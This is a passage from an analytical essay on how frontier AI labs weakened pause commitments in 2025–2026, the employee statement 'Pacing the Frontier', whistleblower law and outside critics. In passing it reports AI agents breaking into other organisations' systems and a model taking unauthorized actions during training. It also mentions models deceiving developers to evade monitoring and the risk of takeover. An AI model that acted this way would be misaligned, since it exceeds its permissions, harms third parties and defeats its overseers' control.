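Until 2026 Anthropic mostly kept the promise and changed the details around it. In 2024 it doubled the interval between full assessments to six months, explaining that the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next level of danger by the time it built models at the current one. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still required stronger safeguards for any model that had crossed a threshold, but those safeguards no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the stricter standard.

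Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some are good. But a company that writes, interprets and amends its own halt condition can weaken its required safeguards just before it needs them, and outsiders will find it hard to tell this from an honest correction.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise itself in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite of the policy. According to Firstpost, an Indian news site, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In version 3.4, Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen" and says it wants to prepare for it.

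Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. If it has or will soon have a very capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will wait until its own are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation safety critics fear most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

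The rewrite also added obligations. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that these reports let the company signal that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptable, even if it goes ahead. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by citing its competitors' actions, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. This gives the trustees a direct say that they don't get from their shares, although the board can change the policy after consulting them. Overall, Anthropic replaced part of a conditional commitment to halt with more disclosure.

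### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI said that it would not release a model if the risk remained "high" after safeguards, and would not develop it further if the risk remained "critical". In an April 2025 revision, OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

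Google DeepMind was less definite from the start. In its May 2024 framework, it said it would pause work or take other steps, such as designing more precise tests, if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other companies adopted something similar.

Also in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies including all three labs promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a limit that each company would set for itself. By early 2026 all three labs' frameworks took rivals' behaviour into account, so one careless company could give the others grounds to relax their own precautions.

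### A threshold met in November 2026

Anthropic's new policy soon faced a test over its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration. On 8 July 2026, Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. METR's reviewers thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by mid-July, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

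The wording of Anthropic's share-sale filings changed quickly before the company declared on 10 November that it had met the threshold. In October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold.

Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. Its policy calls for logs of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for signs of sabotage by people or models. It also calls for ambitious security research, systematic tests of how Claude behaves, and outside review of its risk reports. Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole. For example, it says a developer at this stage should show that even a malicious chief executive could not use its models to cause a catastrophe, but it will not promise to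 meet that standard unilaterally.

Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead probably doesn't apply either, because the company would need clear evidence that no competitor is close. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 days of AI agent work for every day of human work.

Anthropic's 2025 policy already set a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress and tied safeguards to it. The company had also promised not to train or deploy models without the required safeguards, so a determination like the one in November might have forced a halt under that policy. This is uncertain because the old thresholds applied to particular models, and Anthropic does not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has met the new threshold.

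Anthropic deserves some credit for making the determination early. It could have waited for benchmark scores, which show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. But it disclosed the determination in a document that US law requires to be accurate for investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications and would report further, and it completed the share sale ten days later.

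### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on technical methods and forms of governance that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

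The signatories did not ask any company to slow down. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this is why so many could sign, since a person can want a way to slow down without thinking it is time to do so. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

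A copy of the list made on the first day has 1,134 signatories (akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Mowshowitz reprints estimates of the share of each company's staff who signed, based on a slightly later count and LinkedIn headcounts.

| Company | Signatures in the early copy | Estimated share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8 percent |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3 percent |
| Google | 191 | 1.9 percent |
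| Meta | 62 | No estimate |

The other 18 worked mostly at smaller companies. By 2 August, 1,324 people had signed, including Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence (Willison 2026). Almost a quarter of the early signatories were anonymous, so some employees were apparently nervous about signing even this mild a request by name.

Their bosses were less nervous. Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, OpenAI's chief research officer, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and head of safety. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours. The next day Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

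Altman's remark matters because a petition from employees normally puts pressure on their managers. One reader of Mowshowitz's post made this point by comparing the statement with the letter that brought Altman back in 2023. The signers of that letter threatened the board, whereas this statement was addressed to Washington and asked nothing of the companies beyond what they had already agreed to. In June, Anthropic had itself proposed a way for leading labs to slow down or pause together, though with what Fudan University calls "strict limitations". The staff may have persuaded their employers, but the employers may also have accepted only what required no sacrifice. Altman's remark doesn't show how much the wording changed.

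Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went through the statement clause by clause and was glad it existed, but called it "a far cry from real candor". The employees had written about gaining time for security measures and oversight, while Soares would have asked for the option to stop before automated research got out of control. Mowshowitz preferred Soares's wording, but thought many people would not have signed a statement that included the word "stop".

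Seventy of the early signatories left comments, and they did not all want the same thing:

- **How far to go.** Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Grace Atwood, also of Anthropic, wanted to move more research capacity into safety without slowing research down.
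- **Who should act.** Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately, because the risks were too serious for voluntary commitments. John Schulman, now at Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.
- **China.** Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead. Michael Thiessen of Google pointed to China's stated interest in working together on safety.
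- **Power.** Luke Drago of Thinking Machines objected that many plans for a pause would put AI under the control of a few people. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI worried that rules covering only public models would drive the most advanced work out of sight.

The request itself has produced little. *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) cites a report that the Trump administration was seeking support at a G20 meeting in September for principles that discourage governments from creating new AI regulators. Gottheimer (2026), a Democratic congressman, backed the petition in the statement *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, but called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road", which the petition had not requested.

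On 4 September, about five weeks after the labs' employees had asked the government to act, the lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws wrote to the labs. In the letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they urged the labs to work together on coordinated pacing, which they described as probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. They considered their laws the strongest of their kind in the country, but evidently did not think the laws could slow the companies down.

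### What the companies stopped

That summer, both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, and its largest planned run | Riskier reinforcement-learning environments for unreleased models, and some cybersecurity tests |
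| How long | Two weeks, with the largest run still on hold on 18 August | Several weeks, with some environments still off on 1 September |
| Known cost | "Great cost and delays", with no total | No total; about 150 product engineers moved to security and related work |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used by the activity it monitors. This is a continuing cost, but it is much smaller than 20 percent of OpenAI's total spending on computing. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports an outside estimate of $4 million to $15 million for the computing OpenAI used to investigate the break-in, which is of little use for estimating the cost of the pause.

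OpenAI continued smaller training runs and product work. The 2023 letter had asked for a pause of at least 26 weeks in training any system above a certain level, so a two-week pause in one stage of training is a very small part of what the critics wanted.

OpenAI's pause is still the best evidence that a written halt condition can work. On 7 August the company concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks. Its framework committed it to pausing development at that level, and it stopped many of Astra's training and testing jobs until they met stricter security rules. It also delayed the release, which Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described as possibly a first for a frontier lab. But some Astra training continued under the new rules, and OpenAI announced at the same time that it would revise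 the framework and has since released the model.

Anthropic's account is harder to follow. In mid-August it said that its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's announcement four days later. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that Anthropic had paused some training after its own incidents in July. The two statements are compatible because the first concerned whether the models' capabilities required a halt and the second concerned particular training environments. But Anthropic let the public think for two weeks that only OpenAI had paused.

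Both companies had reasons to act apart from pressure from safety critics, since their agents had got into other organisations' systems and they were preparing to sell shares. Critics may still have influenced the response. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. If so, the staff had some leverage. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an OpenAI researcher who writes as Roon wondered whether the pauses were a success for *Pacing the Frontier*. But OpenAI's training pause began before that statement appeared, since Altman was already talking about the pause in July. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing". Outsiders know about the pauses mainly from the companies themselves.

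### Why no company will slow down alone

The companies say that a lab that slows down by itself loses ground to less careful ones and makes nobody safer. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma. A simple version, with invented numbers, shows what a lab gains in each case:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab slows** | 3 | 0 |
| **Lab races** | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the rival does, the lab gains more by racing. If the rival reasons the same way, each gets a payoff of 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both slowed. The two labs need a rule that penalizes racing. Better monitoring doesn't help here, because a lab that can see its rival slowing still prefers to race.

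Suppose the lab thinks that racing ahead alone could cause a catastrophe that also destroys the lab, and so values it at 2 instead of 4. It would then rather slow down if its rival does. If it thinks the chance of its rival slowing down is *p*, slowing is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so slowing is better when *p* is more than one half. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Monitoring and public statements of intent might be enough to get both labs to slow down, since each only has to be fairly confident that the other will.

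Many signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* write as if they were in the second game. In both games, though, a law that makes every lab slow down raises each lab's payoff from 1 to 3. If the competition argument is right, frontier labs will support binding laws that apply to all of them.

It also explains long halts much better than short ones. OpenAI paused for two weeks without any public promise from Anthropic to do the same. Earlier in the summer, Nolan reports, US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks, and the company's sales still grew quickly that summer. The suspension stopped sales of those models but not training, and the government was restricting OpenAI too. Still, it suggests that a leading lab can survive a few weeks' delay.

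Competition also does not explain why the labs had so little ready by 2026, since *Coordinated Pausing* had described a scheme for them years earlier. Some signatories mention antitrust law, which can punish rivals for agreeing to limit what they produce. This is a real obstacle, but companies that wanted such an agreement could have spent those years asking Congress for an exemption.

### Laws that would have applied to everyone

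California nearly enacted a binding version of the demand in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and to have outside auditors check their compliance, and it would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would have applied to every large developer doing business in California, which in practice meant all the American frontier labs.

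OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. OpenAI told state legislators that the bill would slow innovation and that the federal government should regulate the risks it addressed. Anthropic first asked for changes, including the removal of a new state agency and of most enforcement before any harm had occurred. After the bill's author accepted many of them, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it was not certain of this. More than a hundred current and former employees of the leading labs publicly supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

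A year later Newsom signed a weaker law, Senate Bill 53. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI did not endorse it and asked the state to accept compliance with European or federal rules instead.

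So voluntary frameworks became the content of a law rather than simply replacing legislation, and companies can now be held to promises they were previously free to break. But the law lets a company decide what to promise and amend its framework if it publishes the change and a justification. Since its promises are enforceable, the company has a reason to promise less. Anthropic removed its pause commitment in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect. The timing alone doesn't show that the law was the reason, and Anthropic says it deals with the law's requirements in a separate document.

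The companies also disagreed about federal policy. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to shield AI companies from state laws. When Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that spring, Amodei opposed it in *The New York Times* and called for a federal transparency standard. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Greg Brockman of OpenAI later helped fund a political group that had more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favoured stricter rules, and Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group.

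Anthropic's record fits the competition argument fairly well, though the laws it has supported most firmly are about disclosure and would not make any lab stop. OpenAI's record fits it badly. An American law could have removed the pressure that American labs put on one another, which is most of the pressure their employees describe. OpenAI could reply that a California law does not bind Chinese developers, which is true and is an argument for an international agreement.

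### Decoy or groundwork

Partial adoption may have greatly weakened the original demand. In 2023 the critics wanted the labs to stop and someone outside the labs to decide when they could resume. By 2026 the head of a lab could sign a petition about pacing and keep training stronger models, while a critic who still wanted a halt looked extreme beside more than a thousand insiders. Gramsci thought that meeting demands in small doses also deprives people of the chance to act for themselves, and the alarm over the summer's break-ins might have been such a chance.

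An even harsher argument, made in 2026, is that critics spend their attention on decoys and that this attention helps sustain the industry. Applied to *Pacing the Frontier*, this would mean that praising or improving a statement that stops nothing uses up effort that could go into opposing the next training run. It would also make the companies look like partners in solving a problem they are causing. Even Soares's criticism would help sustain the industry in this way.

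This argument is weak because it assumes the attention would have achieved more elsewhere. The 2023 letter was a direct demand to stop and received enormous publicity, but no lab paused. Testing the argument also requires specifying in advance which measures are not decoys. A law that lets an outside body block a training run would be a fair candidate.

On the more hopeful view, a real halt needs tools that don't exist yet, and needs people in rival companies and countries to know that the others want one too. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote in his comment that coordination becomes possible once this is common knowledge, meaning everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. The assurance game supports his point, since a public list of signatures is an easy way to raise each lab's estimate of *p*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave up a great deal to be free to criticise OpenAI, became more optimistic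 about the outcome after the statement appeared.

This view explains the statement's value better than the decoy argument does, but it depends on someone building the tools soon. Mowshowitz expects AI employees to lose their leverage over time. *Pacing the Frontier* also lacks a condition for stopping, which more signatures would not fix. Anthropic's 2023 policy included one, though it was imperfect. Without such a condition, the signatories could get every tool they asked for and still disagree about when to use them.

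## Critics who keep independent standing, and where the comparison with Italy fails

Employees could sign *Pacing the Frontier* at little risk because some of their bosses had signed it too. Opposing an employer takes independent standing, meaning an income, information, legal protection and an audience that the company cannot take away. Hardly anyone with ties to a frontier lab has all four. Three researchers who left labs and testified to lawmakers in the autumn of 2026 had some of them, and two had risked a lot of money to speak.

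### Kokotajlo, Coxon and Turner

Daniel Kokotajlo's work at OpenAI included forecasting the future of AI. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) says he resigned partly because he had lost confidence in the company and partly to speak more freely. He risked equity worth nearly $2 million by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. He now runs a small research nonprofit, the AI Futures Project.

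Jacob Coxon spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon said neither company was acting responsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

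Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still has equity in OpenAI, which would probably lose value if governments slowed both companies down. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later.

So the posts revealed few new facts about either company. Some of their force came from current Anthropic employees. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, confirmed Coxon's account of the staff's beliefs and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Sam Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan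 to keep building.

Amodei may well have been sincere. But when a chief executive accepts most of a critic's argument and keeps the business model, readers who see the two agree about the danger may not notice that they disagree about whether to keep developing AI.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, first tried persuasion from the inside. He wrote 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures to limit what the Pentagon could do with Google's models, and sent them to Demis Hassabis. Hassabis passed them to senior policy staff, who never got back to Turner. Google signed with the Pentagon in April 2026, and Turner left on 9 June without another job. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner concludes that Hassabis's place among the decision-makers had achieved very little, because the contract contained no binding concession to the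 employees who objected. He accepts that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but says the terms were close to the worst he had thought possible.

### Hearings and bills

Within three days of Coxon's posts, dozens of members of Congress responded with calls for urgent action, according to Solender (2026) in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. One representative was promoting a bill to require a kill switch in every AI system, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. But the Republican leaders who controlled both chambers showed little urgency, and the House had four working days left before the elections. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the resignation with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. A week after the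 posts, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were still pressing their leaders for a vote on their bill (Solender, in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

Kokotajlo testified on 30 September, at the same Senate hearing as METR's president. He asked for much more transparency, noting that METR had been able to examine only one of several incidents at OpenAI and had six days on the premises. He also wanted the government to intervene to slow the race. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and he suggested cutting that to, say, 10 percent. The companies could use the rest for safety research and serving customers. To check whether they were really slowing down, he proposed looking for a visible downward bend in progress towards automated AI research.

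After his years at OpenAI, Kokotajlo is asking for slower development, one of the biggest concessions a critic can seek from a lab, rather than a smaller change such as better documentation.

On 5 October all three testified to the New York City Council, which was considering a package of AI bills. Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, reports that Coxon came voluntarily and that the council subpoenaed the other two, a power it rarely uses. Coxon said AI now writes most of the code at these companies and people no longer check it very carefully. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how large the risk was.

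A city council has little power over how a company in California trains its models. But a subpoena helps a witness who has signed a confidentiality agreement, because the witness can say the law required an answer.

### Whether working inside added to their authority

Gramsci thought that a ruling group could disable its opponents for a very long time by absorbing their leaders. Coxon, by contrast, was not a leader of any opposition when he joined a lab. Lawmakers listened to him mainly because he had trained models there. Carson (2026), in *The people building the most powerful AI*, similarly urges Congress to act because the warnings come from the people who make the systems.

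The size of Coxon's audience is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Paddo counts 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI received in 2024, which implies about 6 million for Leike. Leike was far more senior, so inside experience can't explain the difference. The break-in at Hugging Face and the July petition happened between the two resignations, and the public was probably readier to believe a warning by then. Some people also reach politicians without having worked for a frontier lab. Sanders went to see Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in February 2026, seven months before Coxon resigned.

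Inside experience doesn't persuade everyone, either. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

Former insiders have to show that they don't speak for a competitor. When former OpenAI employees publicly opposed the company's plan to free its business from nonprofit control, their group stressed that none of the ex-OpenAI signatories worked at Anthropic, as Goldman reported for Fortune. California's attorney general later obtained changes to the plan, though it is unclear how much the former employees contributed.

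Inside knowledge also goes out of date. Kokotajlo left OpenAI more than two years before his testimony, so he quoted Dan Selsam, who is still there, to describe how its researchers work now. Selsam had written publicly that he barely looks at raw code any more. An opposition led by former employees therefore needs more employees to keep leaving, or current ones who are willing to publish what they see. People gain this kind of authority by helping to build what they later oppose. Coxon's three years of pretraining research presumably made two companies' models somewhat better.

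On balance, working inside a lab seems to have added to these critics' authority, but only after they left or said something their employer would rather they hadn't. Nobody can tell how many others joined with the same convictions and lost them.

### What the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws could not help the employees who signed the 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Sayidali and colleagues explain that these laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but the dangers the employees feared were not illegal.

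California's Senate Bill 53 partly closes that gap. It protects some employees who report a danger even if the company has broken no law:

| Who speaks | About what | Protection under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| An employee whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even a legal one | Yes, if they tell the right people |
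| Any employee of a frontier developer | A breach of SB 53 itself | Yes, if they tell the right people |
| An employee in another kind of job | A catastrophic risk that breaks no law | None, or uncertain |
| A contractor | Anything | None |
| Anyone | Anything they tell the press or the public | None |

The right people to report to are the state attorney general, a federal authority, one of the employee's managers, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem (statute text on FindLaw). The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report but does not have to be correct. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (Counsel Stack, *California § 1107*, 2025). Critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring,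 if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk (Public.Law, *Labor Code section 1107*).

Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. According to Tech Policy Press, the company must update the whistleblower every month on what it has done about a report, and must update its officers and directors at least every quarter, except any accused in the report. An employee who wins a case under the law can recover legal fees, according to the California Legislature.

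LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the boundary of the first group in the table is unclear, and that the law covers only people with employment contracts under California law. An earlier draft also covered contractors. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the legislature removed them in the same round of amendments that cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

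SB 53 would have done little for any of the three who testified. Coxon trained models, so he might not have counted as someone who manages risk, and he addressed the public. Turner objected to a contract that was apparently legal. The law gave Hubinger and Marks no protection for their posts. Its list of permitted recipients also omits outside evaluators such as METR, whose contact at OpenAI lost his job that autumn. The signatories of the 2024 letter had wanted the right to warn the public, but the law gave some later lab employees the right to warn officials.

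The reason for the restriction is that an attorney general can investigate a report and keep the details secret. But this works only if the official acts, and an attorney general has little to prosecute if a danger breaks no law.

In August 2026, several proposals to protect AI whistleblowers were pending in Congress, and Sayidali and colleagues wanted Congress to expand them. A House draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) could work against these protections. It would override state AI laws for three years, which might suspend parts of SB 53.

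The European Union extends its general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of its AI Act. The directive covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects people who go to the press if the authorities have failed to respond or if there is good reason to think the public is in imminent danger. It is broader than California's law in those respects, but it protects only reports about breaches of the law, which is the limitation the 2024 signatories complained about.

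### "We Will Not Be Divided"

Employees who act together are harder to punish than one employee acting alone. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI published the open letter *We Will Not Be Divided*. They asked their leaders to "put aside their differences" and keep refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight (Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports nearly a thousand signatures.

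The signatories thought the Pentagon was playing on each company's fear that the others would give in, which would work only as long as nobody knew where the others stood. They were reasoning as in an assurance game, where refusing becomes safe if every lab knows that the rest will refuse. The strategy required the labs' leaders to want the same thing as the signatories, but OpenAI's leaders made their own agreement with the Pentagon.

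Still, the protests had some effect at OpenAI. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said that OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. One legal expert thought OpenAI's contract seemed to give some guarantee against certain kinds of mass surveillance. The employees can't claim all the credit, since the customer boycott also put pressure on OpenAI.

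Some staff at the two companies later supported Anthropic in court, which Fortune (2026) called an unusual show of solidarity between rivals' employees. Turner persuaded Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to sign the brief.

On Monday 27 April, more than 560 Google employees published another letter, asking the chief executive to refuse classified military work. The company signed a deal for such work at four o'clock that afternoon, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The agreement permits the use of Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose" (The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*). Nolan adds that the wording on surveillance and autonomous weapons creates no enforceable obligation, and that Google has to adjust its models' safety settings if the government asks.

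Nolan's interviewees gave several reasons why a petition failed at Google eight years after one had helped to end Project Maven. Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, which made organising harder. Layoffs had made employees more cautious. Several competitors had already accepted similar terms, so refusing looked riskier and agreeing looked normal. Many employees did not know about the deal because Google never announced it internally.

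Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, is more hopeful about employees' power, and cites earlier work by Haydn Belfield to argue that AI researchers have bargaining power because they are scarce and share a culture. The events at Google suggest that this power belongs mainly to a few people. Turner believes that Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to resign, and guesses from the lack of anything binding in the contract that he never made the threat, though Dean might have made it and lost. But OpenAI's employees won in November 2023 when nearly all of them said they would leave, and the signatories of *We Will Not Be Divided* made no such threat.

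### The opposition outside

Many of the people who object to the AI race have never worked for a lab or taken its money. Few of them turn up to protests. In March 2026, the Stop the AI Race demonstration outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The year before, a handful of activists in the Bay Area, Britain and India had gone on hunger strike, including Michaël Trazzi, who fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch of the protest group PauseAI, has said that people who really understand AI safety tend not to like protesting.

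Public opinion is much more favourable to the critics than these numbers suggest. Transformer cites an NBC News poll in which American voters had, on balance, an even worse view of AI than of the immigration enforcement agency ICE. In Britain, 72 percent told the Ada Lovelace Institute that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent two years earlier (Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*). But in another survey, extinction came last among people's worries about AI in every demographic group, behind jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance.

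Protest groups and insiders have an uneasy relationship. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US complains that some people in AI safety still divide companies into good and bad ones, although all are in the same race. He thinks climate campaigners learned decades ago not to trust industry. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, has remarked that it would look suspicious if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. On the other side, Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argues that a mass movement would drop extinction risk in favour of easier causes and damage the experts' credibility. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will legislate only for groups that organise.

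Violence has made insiders more wary. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had posted on PauseAI's public forum. PauseAI condemned the attack. Researchers at Social Change Lab, which studies protest, say that a movement's radicals can help its moderates by drawing attention to the issue. Insulate Britain blocked roads and annoyed the public, but more moderate campaigners for home insulation then made progress. The researchers also warn that violence can discredit the whole movement.

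The two groups have recently moved closer together. Soares, who had spent years doing technical research and trying to persuade specialists, spoke at the San Francisco protest. Kokotajlo and Turner now say in public hearings much of what the protesters have been saying outside the offices.

Independence doesn't guarantee that a critic will speak. Turner recalls that Stuart Russell, a professor who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for more than a decade, promised onstage to poll his organisation's members and push it for a statement supporting AI companies against government coercion. Turner says neither the poll nor the statement appeared. By his account, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had signed a call for limits on autonomous weapons months earlier, also stayed publicly silent about the dispute. None of the three depended on a frontier lab for a salary. They may have had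 good reasons, or thought the dispute didn't concern them. But if independent critics also keep quiet, an employee's silence is weaker evidence of absorption.

### Shared aims and missing followers

Gramsci's Italy differs from this case in ways that could make the comparison worthless. One difference is that many safety critics wanted someone to build advanced AI, so it is hard to describe them as opponents whom the labs absorbed. Several of them founded the companies that are building it, and Coxon trained models for a living until the day he resigned.

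A follower of Gramsci could reply that the Action Party wanted a united Italy as much as Cavour did, and still failed to get a republic. Critics who want advanced AI can likewise lose on how fast companies build it and who has the power to stop them. This reply answers the objection when it concerns people who asked for a slower pace or an outside veto before they joined a lab, but not when it concerns people like Amodei, who apparently never asked for either.

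Another difference is that safety critics are a profession, made up of researchers, lawyers and policy staff with similar educations and often the same employers. No class of people depends on them to win its demands, so when a lab hires their leaders, it leaves hardly any followers behind.

But the Action Party had the same weakness. McCoy advises safety critics to treat the public almost as Gramsci thought the party should have treated the peasants. Leicht's fear that popular demands would overwhelm the cause resembles the party's fear of the peasants.

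This reply is incomplete, because Italian peasants wanted land, which the Moderates could not give them without hurting their own supporters, while AI companies could grant much of what the public wants from them. A lab could protect children better, label its products and pay to retrain workers while still training stronger models as fast as it can. A ban on new data centres would threaten the business model by limiting computing power, but it is only one of many popular demands. Even a successful alliance between the critics and the public might therefore produce concessions that do not slow development. The critics are weak because they lack a mass following, as Gramsci's theory predicts. But the theory does not adequately explain a real difference from Italy, which is that the public is not united behind one demand that would threaten the companies' business.

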